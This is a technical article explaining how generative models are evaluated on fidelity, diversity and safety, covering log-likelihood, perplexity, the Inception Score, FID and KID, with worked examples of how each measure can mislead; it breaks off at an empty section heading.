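# Judging Generative Models on Fidelity, Diversity and Safety Together

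## What is being judged, and the proposal to use several criteria

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. An image generator trained on photographs of animals produces new pictures of animals. A language model learns from text and continues a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Other generative models propose molecules, synthesise speech, or write artificial patient records that researchers can study when the law bars them from using real ones.

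Statisticians describe all of these using two probability distributions. Real data come from the real distribution, p, which nobody knows in full, and the model's outputs are draws from the model distribution, q. Training is meant to bring q close to p using only a finite sample, but Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) point out in *Generative Models for Security* that innumerable distributions are compatible with any one training set. They also note that the result is hard to score because there are no correct answers to check it against. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, can be scored by counting its correct answers, but there is no single correct picture of a cat. Evaluators can, however, set aside some real examples before training. These held-out data are a fresh sample from p, so a model that has only memorised its training examples should do badly on them.

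The distribution q depends on the sampling settings as well as the trained network. Many image generators have a setting called guidance, which pushes the output towards the requested class or prompt. Turning it up tends to give pictures that fit the request better and look more alike. A score applies only to the setting at which it was measured, so a fair comparison of two models has to report the setting used for each.

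Comparing real and generated examples directly is also difficult. Shifting a photograph by two pixels changes nearly every number in the file, even though the picture looks the same. Evaluators therefore usually pass both sets through a feature encoder first, a trained network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers so that examples with similar content end up close together. Any distance they compute afterwards will miss differences that the encoder doesn't capture.

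### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that real animal pictures are half cats, a quarter dogs and a quarter birds. Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is in one draw:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A cat has probability 1/2 and contributes 1 bit of surprise, while a dog and a bird each have probability 1/4 and contribute 2 bits. The average surprise, weighted by how often each animal occurs, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

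Now take a model that draws a quarter cats, a quarter dogs and half birds. Someone who expects the model's frequencies but meets real pictures is surprised by 2 bits at each cat, 2 at each dog and 1 at each bird, or 1.75 bits on average. This average is the cross-entropy. The excess over 1.5, here 0.25 bits, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is a statistical divergence, meaning a number for how different two probability distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order of the distributions matters. For example, a second model might draw half cats, half dogs and no birds. Producing only a few of the kinds of example found in the real data is called mode collapse. KL(p‖q) is now infinite, because a quarter of real pictures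 show birds, to which the model gives probability zero. KL(q‖p) is only 0.5 bits, because everything the model draws is plausible.

An evaluator can compare models by KL(p‖q) without knowing p. A model's log-likelihood, the average log probability it gives to held-out examples, estimates the negative of the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is KL(p‖q) plus the entropy of p, which is the same for every model, so ranking models by higher log-likelihood amounts to ranking them by lower KL(p‖q).

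KL(p‖q) reaches zero only for a perfect model, but it is not enough as the only criterion, because real models are imperfect and divergences differ in which imperfections they penalise most. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that fell into separate clusters. Minimising KL(p‖q) gave a wide bell that covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there were none. Minimising either of two other measures of difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the maximum mean discrepancy, gave a bell that covered one cluster and ignored the rest. Which fit is better depends on the application. Compression needs a model that gives reasonable probability to every plausible image, because an image with tiny probability takes very many bits to store. Filling in a damaged photograph may need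 only one plausible answer.

### What each family of models allows an evaluator to compute

Log-likelihood is useful only if the evaluator can obtain it. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) distinguish a model's ability to generate samples, to compute the probability density of its own samples, and to compute the density of arbitrary data. Evaluating log-likelihood on held-out data requires the last ability, and the main families of model differ greatly in whether they have it.

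Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, split an example into an ordered series of parts and predict each part from those before it. The probability of the whole example is the product of these conditional probabilities. If a model assigns the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the sentence has probability 0.01. This calculation is exact, and it is fast because the model can often compute all the terms in parallel when the full text is available, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time.

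Normalising flows also give an exact density. They pass simple random noise through a series of reversible transformations and track how much each one stretches or squeezes the space. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives the simplest case, which is doubling numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doubled numbers fill an interval twice as long, so the density falls from 1 to 1/2. A real flow tracks such changes in thousands of dimensions. The design is constrained because every step must be reversible and the noise must have as many dimensions as the data.

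A variational autoencoder (VAE) drops that constraint. It draws a short hidden code z, and a decoder network turns the code into an image or record. Computing the probability of a given image requires adding up the contributions of every code that might have produced it, and that integral is intractable. The model therefore trains on the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can never exceed the true log-likelihood but may fall well below it. As a result, comparing bounds can rank two models wrongly. If one has a bound of −100 and the other −105, the second may still be the better model, because its true log-likelihood might be −95.

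Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data in many small steps and then generate by starting from pure noise. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe them as trained, like VAEs, on a lower bound of the likelihood. Duarte and colleagues explain that one can rewrite the denoising process as an ordinary differential equation, a rule for smooth deterministic motion, and then compute the log-likelihood exactly by following an example back to noise. So although diffusion models are usually said to offer only a bound, an evaluator with full access can find the exact value.

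Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce samples without defining an explicit probability density. A generator network turns random noise into images while a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Chen compares the trained generator to a simulator, which specifies how to make data but not how probable any given example is. Even if the density were known, it would not help much. Duarte and colleagues observe that a GAN's noise typically has fewer dimensions than its images, so its outputs lie on a thin surface in the space of all images, and almost every real photograph lies off that surface and gets a likelihood of zero. Yet GAN images often look better than those of VAEs or flows. The recurring complaint about GANs is mode collapse, and Wright and colleagues describe well-trained GANs as often strong on quality but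 poor at recovering the variety of the original data.

For most people who evaluate models, access matters more than architecture. A company that offers a language model through a web interface could compute exact likelihoods for any text, but a customer who receives only the finished text cannot, just as someone evaluating a GAN cannot. Some services return token probabilities, but outsiders cannot rely on this.

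### The case for several criteria

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large-scale Generative Simulation Artificial Intelligence* that no single criterion for generative performance applies universally, because applications vary and judgements of quality are partly subjective. They propose instead to judge every model on fidelity (how closely individual samples resemble real data), diversity (how much of the variety in the real data the samples cover) and safety. Their paper is a short commentary, mostly about using generative models to build simulations, and only a small part of it covers evaluation.

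They justify fidelity by the risk of harm, since a medical dialogue system that produces something unlike sound medical advice can hurt someone. They treat diversity as part of the nature of generation, because a generative model is supposed to capture the full range of possible examples. But they add that the right amount of diversity depends on how much context the model has and how complex the data are. In inpainting, for example, a model fills in the missing part of an image, and the more pixels it is given, the less its completions should vary.

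In the animal pictures, the kind of animal has 1.5 bits of entropy when nothing is visible. If a patch of fur rules out birds, cats are twice as probable as dogs and the entropy drops to about 0.92 bits. Once a cat's face is visible, the entropy is zero. A model that still painted a dog's body under the cat's face would have more diverse output but would be worse. Extra context never raises entropy on average, although a single odd clue may. A low diversity score is therefore evidence of failure only if real completions for the same context are more varied.

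In the commentary, safety mostly concerns data. Wang and colleagues worry about dataset bias, whether from deliberate manipulation or careless sampling, and about models that keep learning from the open internet, where anyone can plant material. They call protection against data-level attacks urgent. They do not spell out the strongest argument for a separate safety criterion, which is that fidelity and diversity both compare the model's output with real examples. If those examples have been tampered with or come from a skewed population, a model that matches them perfectly will reproduce the fault and still score well.

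*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) audits six representative works on vision-language data. Most measured fidelity, one explicitly evaluated diversity, and none explicitly reported a safety evaluation. The sample is tiny, but evaluators seem to neglect diversity and safety.

Wang and colleagues also describe the properties of a good evaluation scheme. It should be model-agnostic, needing only a model's outputs whatever the architecture, and domain-agnostic, working for images, text and records alike. The preprint adds that it should be end-to-end but doesn't define the term, which probably means testing the whole path from training data and input to the use made of the output. The scheme should also combine judgements of each output on its own (the sample level) with judgements of a set of outputs as a whole (the distribution level).

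Much of this was already in print. Theis and colleagues argued in 2015 that a model that does well on one common criterion may not do well on another, and that people should evaluate a model for its intended application. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2018) reviewed more than 24 quantitative measures and found no consensus on which was best. Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) came closest in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, where they called for domain- and model-agnostic metrics and built some. Their metrics covered fidelity, diversity and generalisation, with generalisation meaning that a model does not simply copy its training examples. Wang and colleagues use safety instead of generalisation and do not mention copying. This leaves a gap, because a model that reproduces its training set can score very well on both fidelity and diversity.

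Alaa and colleagues also show why both levels of judgement matter. They imagine a collection of cat pictures, mainly orange tabbies and calicos, with a few exotic caracals. If a model draws far too many tabbies, each image is still a fine picture of a tabby, and the problem is visible only in the set as a whole. Conversely, one generated record that exposes a real patient is a serious failure, but it barely changes an average over 50,000 records. Sample-level scores also let an auditor discard bad outputs one by one, which a single divergence for the whole set does not allow.

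The commentary offers little practical guidance. It introduces no metric or protocol, reports no experiment, and leaves open how to weigh a gain in fidelity against a loss in diversity. It asks for a model-agnostic scheme but names log-likelihood as a standard measure of fidelity. These fit together badly, because GANs and most models behind an interface do not provide log-likelihoods. Log-likelihood is also a doubtful measure of fidelity, since the model that never drew a bird had flawless fidelity but infinite KL(p‖q).

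The preprint also gives the Inception Score as an example of a statistical divergence. The score rises when an image classifier assigns each generated image to one class with high probability and the predicted classes vary across images. It includes a KL divergence, but both distributions in it come from generated images. Because the score never compares the output with real data, it cannot measure how far q is from p. Wang and colleagues dropped both the Inception Score and the phrase "end-to-end" from the version that *The Innovation* published in September 2023.

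A harder problem is finding a sound way to measure fidelity and diversity, even when people agree on them as criteria. *Position* (2025) tested existing fidelity and diversity metrics with simple sanity checks, each with a fixed pass mark, and every metric failed many of them.

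## Computing and reading the log-likelihood

To measure a model's log-likelihood, an evaluator computes log q(x) for each held-out example x and averages the results. The average is in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Many papers report the negative of this average, the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. Two results are comparable only if the evaluators prepared the data in the same way, and the required preparation differs between images and text.

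### Images: added noise and bits per dimension

An image file usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but normalising flows and many diffusion models define a density over continuous values. A density can be arbitrarily high on a narrow enough interval. Suppose a model of a single pixel splits its probability equally among 256 spikes of width 0.001, one at each whole number. Its density at every whole number is 1/(256 × 0.001), or about 3.9. Narrowing the spikes to a width of 0.000001 raises the density to about 3,900. As the spikes narrow, the log-likelihood grows without limit, even on held-out images, although the model has learned only that pixel values are whole numbers.

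The standard remedy is dequantisation, which means adding random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to every value. A 17 becomes some number between 17 and 18, and a narrow spike at 17 now misses almost every example. Theis and colleagues show why the resulting score is meaningful. Let Q(x) be the total probability that the continuous model puts in the box of noisy versions of image x. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

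∫ log q(x + u) du ≤ log ∫ q(x + u) du = log Q(x)

where u is the noise. The score on noisy data is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a proper discrete model of the original images. Q(x) is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the spikes no longer help.

Larger images have more values to predict, so researchers divide by the number of values, D:

bits per dimension = −log₂ q(x) / D

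A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. A model that treats all 256 values as equally likely scores exactly 8 bits per dimension, the same as the uncompressed file, and a lower score means the model has learned something. Rescaling the pixels to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the density by 256 in every dimension, which makes the score look 8 bits per dimension better. *StAD* (2026), a paper on fast likelihood calculation, includes an offset in its bits-per-dimension formula to correct this kind of shift. Other transformations can also make scores incomparable. *Variational Polya Tree* (2025) reran earlier experiments because the original log-likelihoods applied to logit-transformed data and could not be compared across methods.

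The choice of noise has a small effect on the log-likelihood. In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), Shen, Gan and Ling report 3.09 bits per dimension with uniform noise and 3.01 with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise on ImageNet-32, a collection of small photographs.

### Text: perplexity

Text is already made of discrete tokens and needs no added noise. The usual unit is perplexity, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion language models, define as

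perplexity = exp[ −(sum of log q(x) over all texts) / (total number of tokens) ]

A three-token sentence with probability 0.01 has a perplexity of 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing each token from about 4.6 equally likely candidates. For several texts, the formula pools all the tokens, which is not the same as averaging the perplexities of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues require a comparison to use the same texts, the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the same context boundaries and the same scoring convention. The tokeniser matters a lot. If another tokeniser split that sentence into five pieces and the model still gave the whole sentence a probability of 0.01, its perplexity would be 100^(1/5), or about 2.5. The score would nearly halve even though the model predicted the sentence no better.

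### Comparing models that offer only a bound

For VAEs and most diffusion models, the reported figure is a bound on the log-likelihood, so ranking models by it can put them in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues explain that the gap between the bound and the true value depends on how well the hidden variables used in the calculation match those the model implies for the text. Because perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood per token, a gap of 0.1 nats per token inflates it by about 10.5%.

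They also measured how sensitive a bound can be. They froze a trained diffusion language model, LangFlow, and changed only the spread of the noise used in the calculation. A 1% change raised the reported perplexity from 34.7 to 37.4. For images, Shen and colleagues report 3.53 bits per dimension for their diffusion models on ImageNet-32 under the usual bound and about 3.01 under a new bound they derived, a difference of roughly 1,600 bits per image.

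Comparisons between different designs are the least reliable, because the gap depends on a model's hidden structure, as Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers*. *SOL* (2026) gives the example of diffusion language models, whose bounds seem to differ in tightness depending on whether the model corrupts text by masking tokens or by swapping in random ones.

A diffusion model's perplexity bound shows whether it has a better likelihood than an autoregressive model only if the bound is below the autoregressive model's exact perplexity. If the bound is 18 and the exact perplexity is 20 on the same test, the diffusion model has the better likelihood, because its true perplexity is at most 18. If the bound is 22, its true perplexity could be above or below 20, so the comparison is inconclusive. This assumes that the calculation is accurate.

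An evaluator with more computing time can tighten a bound by drawing several values of the hidden variables for each example and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm. With exact weights, the bound approaches the true value as the number of draws grows. In practice the weights are often noisy estimates, and Jiang and colleagues show that the noise can look like this improvement. In their example the gap is zero from the start, yet the estimate keeps falling until it is below the true negative log-likelihood. A falling curve is therefore evidence of a tighter bound only if the evaluator has also checked the numerical error.

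### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

Even an exact log-likelihood is a poor guide to what the output looks like. Theis and colleagues report a simple construction that separates the two. Take a very good image model with density g, and a useless one with density n that produces only static. Build a mixture that uses the good model 1% of the time:

m(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x)

Ninety-nine of every hundred images from the mixture are static. But its density at any image is at least 0.01 g(x), so

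log m(x) ≥ log g(x) − ln 100

The loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, however bad the other model is. On a 32 by 32 colour image, that is 6.64 bits spread over 3,072 dimensions, or about 0.002 bits per dimension. Papers commonly report two decimal places, so the loss might not show. By comparison, Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats on images of this size.

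The argument works because log-likelihood adds up over every dimension, while the penalty for rarely using the good model applies only once per image. The same holds for long texts. In a document of 1,024 tokens, a penalty of 4.61 nats is 0.0045 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.09.

The reverse case is a lookup table that stores the training images and returns one at random. Its samples are excellent because they are real photographs, but it assigns zero probability to any new image. Adding imperceptible noise around each stored image makes the log-likelihood finite but still very poor. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level and a held-out photograph differs from its nearest stored neighbour by 20 levels at a typical pixel. The negative log-likelihood is then about 290 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for a model that assigns equal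 probability to all 256 grey levels.

The held-out test therefore detects a model that only copies training images, but not one that copies them part of the time. If the lookup table replaces the static in the mixture, 99% of the output consists of training images, yet the log-likelihood drops by at most 4.61 nats. Detecting this requires a separate test for copied training data.

Likelihood and image quality can also disagree in ordinary training, not just in an impractical model that emits static 99% of the time. Shen and colleagues list published results for W-PCDM, a diffusion model that builds images in stages, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. With a training loss weighted for likelihood, it reached 2.35 bits per dimension and a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better) of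 6.23. With a different weighting, the FID improved to 2.42, but the bits per dimension rose to 10.31. That is worse than assigning equal probability to every pixel value, although the reported figure may be a loose upper bound on the true one.

### Why Parzen-window estimates are unsafe

GANs provide no usable density, so for years researchers estimated one with Parzen windows. They drew samples from the model, often 10,000, placed a small bell-shaped bump on each, and treated the sum of the bumps as the model's density. They then computed the log-likelihood of held-out images under this density.

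With many dimensions, almost every held-out image is far from every bump. Theis and colleagues tried the method on patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, using a simple model whose true log-likelihood they could calculate. The estimate was still far off with a very large number of samples. One might hope that it would at least put models in the right order, but their results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rule that out:

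| Source of the samples | Parzen estimate (nats, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| k-means centres | 313 |
| Moment-matching network with an autoencoder | 282 |
| True distribution (real training images) | 243 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Early diffusion model | 220 |
| Deep belief network | 138 |

The top-scoring method is barely a generative model. Theis and colleagues used k-means, which groups similar images and averages each group, to make 10,000 average digits, and then picked from these at random. The true log-likelihood of this method is minus infinity, because it can produce only 10,000 images. It probably scores well because an average digit sits in the middle of its group, closer to most new digits than a real example would be. A measure that scores blurred averages above real data can't be used to judge how close a model is to the real distribution, and Theis and colleagues advise against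 it unless an application specifically calls for that loss.

### What log-likelihood measures well

Log-likelihood is still a valid measure of how well a model can compress images. An ideal lossless compression scheme based on the model needs −log₂ Q(x) bits to store image x. The mixture with static's good score is justified by this measure, since using it in place of the good model adds less than one byte per image.

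The link to compression also holds in practice. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes. Shen and colleagues report that FLIF, a conventional lossless image format, uses 4.14 bits per dimension, or about 1,590 bytes per image. Their own diffusion model, with a likelihood score of 2.50 bits per dimension, compressed the images to 2.57, or about 990 bytes each. The receiver also needs a copy of the network, so this method reduces the total data only over many images.

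Theis and colleagues make a second defence, which is that the mixture can still classify images or fill in missing parts. When the mixture receives a real image x and has to predict a label, it weighs the predictions of its two components by how well each explains x. The weight on the good model is

α = σ(ln g(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns large positive numbers into values close to 1. If the good model needs 3.5 bits per dimension and the static needs 8, the difference over a CIFAR-10 image is more than 9,000 nats. Subtracting ln 99, about 4.6, changes nothing, and α is 1 for all practical purposes. The static dominates when the mixture generates from scratch and vanishes once it has a real image to work from. Filling in a damaged photograph works the same way as long as enough of the picture remains visible.

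Pynadath and colleagues describe likelihood as a useful proxy for how well a large language model will perform after further training. They don't extend this to small research models, which usually get no further training and which people judge on their raw output.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Log-likelihood doesn't reliably measure how closely an image resembles the training data, so it can fail to identify images that don't belong. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a normalising flow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, then scored held-out CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images needed 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.389, so the model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, by about 3,300 bits per image. An autoregressive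 model and a VAE showed the same pattern. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

Better models have not removed the problem. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found it in a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared flows of various sizes trained on face photographs and found no strong association between how good the generative model was and how well it identified CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution.

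Part of the explanation is that the most probable outcome need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Similarly, a plain image can have a high density even though the model would almost never generate it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed flagging batches whose average log-likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It works poorly when two datasets get similar likelihoods.

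Simplicity seems to account for much of the rest. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model. Smooth, uncluttered images came first under the flow, autoregressive and diffusion models. The ranking from PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first.

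They then retrained some models on only one image, the most complex in the training set. Glow still ranked the test images almost as before, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two stages of training. The autoregressive model iGPT also kept nearly the same ranking, but PixelCNN++, which is autoregressive too, had a correlation of 0.13. For Glow and iGPT at least, the high density of simple images can't be explained by how common such images were in training.

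Lu and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier explanation from Nalisnick and colleagues, who had attributed the effect partly to the lower variance of the house-number pixels. Adding faint noise to the house-number images pushed their likelihood below that of the CIFAR-10 images, even though their variance barely changed, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and stayed below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

Applying likelihood to features instead of pixels helps detect foreign images, provided the features are good. Ding and colleagues ran photographs through a feature encoder and trained a diffusion model on the output. They measured detection by AUROC, roughly the chance that a familiar image scores higher than a foreign one, so guessing gives 50%. The average over four foreign datasets was 93% with the DINOv2 encoder and 64% with MAE. With DINOv2, measuring the distance to the nearest familiar images did equally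 well, so detection performance appears to depend mostly on the encoder.

Comparing two models' log-likelihoods on the same held-out images is still valid, because both are scored on the same mix of simple and complex pictures. But log-likelihood is unsuitable as a fidelity score for individual images, which is how Wang and colleagues used it, because a plain picture could outscore a detailed and realistic one.

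### Text that scores better as it becomes repetitive

Diffusion language models refine many tokens in parallel instead of writing one at a time, and their exact likelihood is generally intractable. Franca and Tong (2026) explain in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that computing it for models that work on continuous vectors would require adding up the probability of every vector that decodes to the text. Researchers mostly use generative perplexity instead, which is the perplexity of the diffusion model's output under a fixed autoregressive model, typically GPT-2 Large, and so is not a log-likelihood of real data.

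Franca and Tong split the logarithms of the two measures into parts. Leaving aside the division by text length, and writing r for the scoring model, they are:

- perplexity on held-out text: H(p) + KL(p‖q)
- generative perplexity: H(q) + KL(q‖r)

H(p) is a fixed property of the test data. H(q) is the entropy of the model's output, so generative perplexity can fall simply because the output has become less varied. If entropy drops by 0.3 nats per token and the divergence stays the same, generative perplexity falls by 26%. A model that always outputs the sequence with the highest probability under r gets the best possible score, better than a perfect copy of r would get.

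Jiang and colleagues show the size of the effect with 512 real web texts, which have a generative perplexity of 15.14. Replacing them all with copies of one chosen passage lowered it to 6.43. Using distinct texts that each repeated their own opening lowered it to 4.63.

Researchers know about this weakness and usually also report unigram entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are within each output. *RangeSWA* (2026), for example, adds a count of repeated four-word sequences and strikes out some results with an entropy below 5. Such checks catch looping text but miss a model that writes the same varied passage every time. The copied passage in the test by Jiang and colleagues had an entropy of 5.74, above the 5.44 of the real texts. Franca and Tong wrote a program that repeatedly recites the 400 most common tokens in order. It scored 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real text and slightly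 better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. The program's output also had the highest entropy in their comparison.

More careful averaging won't fix this, because the problem lies in scoring outputs one at a time. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) prove that for any two such scores, a generator needs at most two distinct outputs to achieve any given optimal trade-off between them. This result also limits a remedy from Pynadath and colleagues, who found that small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, could reverse the ranking of three models. They propose plotting perplexity against entropy over a range of temperatures. This avoids an arbitrary choice of temperature, but both measures still score each output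 separately.

The problem affects comparisons between real models too. Amin and colleagues compared MDLM, an older diffusion language model, with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model trained to need fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct had better generative perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. A separate language model graded unlabeled groups of eight outputs on quality and variety of content. It rated MDLM higher on quality in seven comparisons, with one tie, and higher on variety in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible text. The grader may have biases, but unlike perplexity, it could compare one output with another.

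However, a fall in generative perplexity is not always a sign of collapse. When Amin and colleagues sampled MDLM at 64 steps with settings that made improbable tokens rarer, generative perplexity fell from 155 to 41 and unigram entropy also fell, yet the grader found the outputs both better and more varied. Lowering the temperature also worsened the model's predictions of held-out text in all 15 settings they tested, so choosing the temperature by likelihood would have meant keeping the original one. Likelihood scores each prediction separately, but this kind of model fills in several tokens at once without ensuring that they fit together, so it can complete a city's name as "New Angeles".

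## Comparing generated and real samples with a single number

Several measures need only a model's outputs and, unlike generative perplexity, score a whole set of them at once. The evaluator passes the samples through a feature encoder and reduces the features to one score. Each measure discards different information in that reduction and can miss faults that only the discarded information would reveal.

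### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first judged their models by asking online workers to tell generated images from real ones. Workers who got feedback on their mistakes learned to spot the flaws, which changed the results drastically. As an automatic substitute, the researchers used Inception, a network trained to sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

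For each generated image x, the classifier gives every class y a probability, c(y|x). Averaging these over all the images gives c(y), the mix of classes in the whole set. The Inception Score (IS) measures how far the individual predictions are from the average:

IS = exp[ average over x of KL( c(y|x) ‖ c(y) ) ]

The logarithm of the score equals the entropy of c(y) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Salimans and colleagues found that the score agreed well with human judgement. They advised using about 50,000 samples because the score partly measures diversity.

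Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and a model produces only one perfect picture of each, in equal numbers. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 for every image, while c(y) is 0.1 for each class. The KL divergence is therefore ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 for every image, and the score is 10, the highest possible with ten classes. A model with more variety within each class could not score higher. If the model collapses to a single class, every prediction equals the average and the score is 1, the lowest possible. If it produces all ten classes equally often, but the images are so blurry that the classifier gives 55% to the right class and 5% to each of the others, the score is about 1.9.

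The score also ignores how common each class is in the real data. The real animal pictures from the entropy example have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so they would score 2^1.5, or about 2.8, even with a perfect classifier. A model that generated the three animals equally often would score 3, which is higher than the score of the real pictures.

By 2018 the Inception Score was the most widely used measure for image generators, but Barratt and Sharma (2018) argued in *A Note on the Inception Score* that it gave no useful guidance for comparing models. Researchers mostly applied it to models trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes don't match the ImageNet classes that the score's classifier predicts. "Moving Van", "Fox Squirrel" and "Milk Can" were among the ten labels the classifier used most for real CIFAR-10 photographs. Its predictions for those photographs had an average entropy of 4.7 bits, compared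 with 2.0 for ImageNet photographs and 6.5 for random static.

Barratt and Sharma also showed that the Inception Score is easy to game. Starting from static, they repeatedly adjusted the pixels to make the classifier more confident of one class, then moved on to the next class. The resulting images scored 986 out of a possible 1,000, while real ImageNet photographs scored about 64. They warned that researchers who pick models by their Inception Score are also optimizing for the score, only more slowly.

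### The Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the FID to bring real images into the comparison. The evaluator runs the real images through Inception but stops at the last pooling layer, before the network picks a class. This gives 2,048 numbers per image. From these the evaluator computes the mean of each feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. After doing the same for 50,000 generated images, the evaluator computes

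FID = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + Tr[ Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^(1/2) ]

where μ is a mean, Σ is a covariance matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the two sets. The second compares their spreads and correlations. If both sets of features were bell-shaped, the formula would give the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.

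A fuller comparison would include higher moments, such as the averages of cubes and fourth powers. The paper kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons". In its tests, FID rose steadily as the researchers added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs, or mixed more ImageNet pictures into a set of faces.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. Take a real distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three generators:

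| Generator (mean, standard deviation) | Fault | Squared gap in means | Squared gap in deviations | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | too narrow | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | too wide | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 1) | shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The three generators get identical scores, although their faults need different remedies. Log-likelihood would distinguish the narrow generator from the other two. If all the distributions are Gaussian, KL(p‖q) is 0.81 nats for the narrow generator and about 0.13 for each of the others.

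FID can also improve while diversity gets worse. A generator with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.6 has an FID of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Replacing the shifted generator with this one lowers FID by a fifth, although the output loses 40% of its spread.

### The Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, objected that Inception features aren't bell-shaped. They are never negative, and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. Their alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), is a squared maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two images' features are, and compares average similarities within and between the two sets:

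KID = average k(generated, generated) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(generated, real)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero. The kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³

where x·y multiplies matching features and adds up the products, and d is the number of features. With a single feature, the cube expands to 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³, and averaging over pairs gives

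KID = 3(gap in average x)² + 3(gap in average x²)² + (gap in average x³)²

KID therefore also compares skewness, which FID leaves out. For bell-shaped versions of the three generators above, KID is 1.69 for the narrow one, 4.69 for the wide one and 3.58 for the shifted one. The scores now differ, but the narrow generator gets the best KID even though it is the worst by log-likelihood. The score still doesn't show whether a generator is too narrow, too wide or shifted.

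Evaluators leave out each image's similarity to itself when estimating the within-set averages. This makes the estimate correct on average for any number of images, whereas FID comes out too high in small samples. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) notes that the estimate can be slightly negative, and that a low KID need not mean that a model covers the full real distribution, because the cubic kernel compares nothing beyond third powers.

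A Gaussian kernel, under which similarity fades with distance, removes that limit. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated radiology images, uses this kernel because it makes the discrepancy zero only if the two distributions are identical. However, the evaluator must choose how quickly similarity fades, and Bińkowski and colleagues preferred the cubic kernel partly because it needs no such tuning.

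### Noise that scores better than photographs

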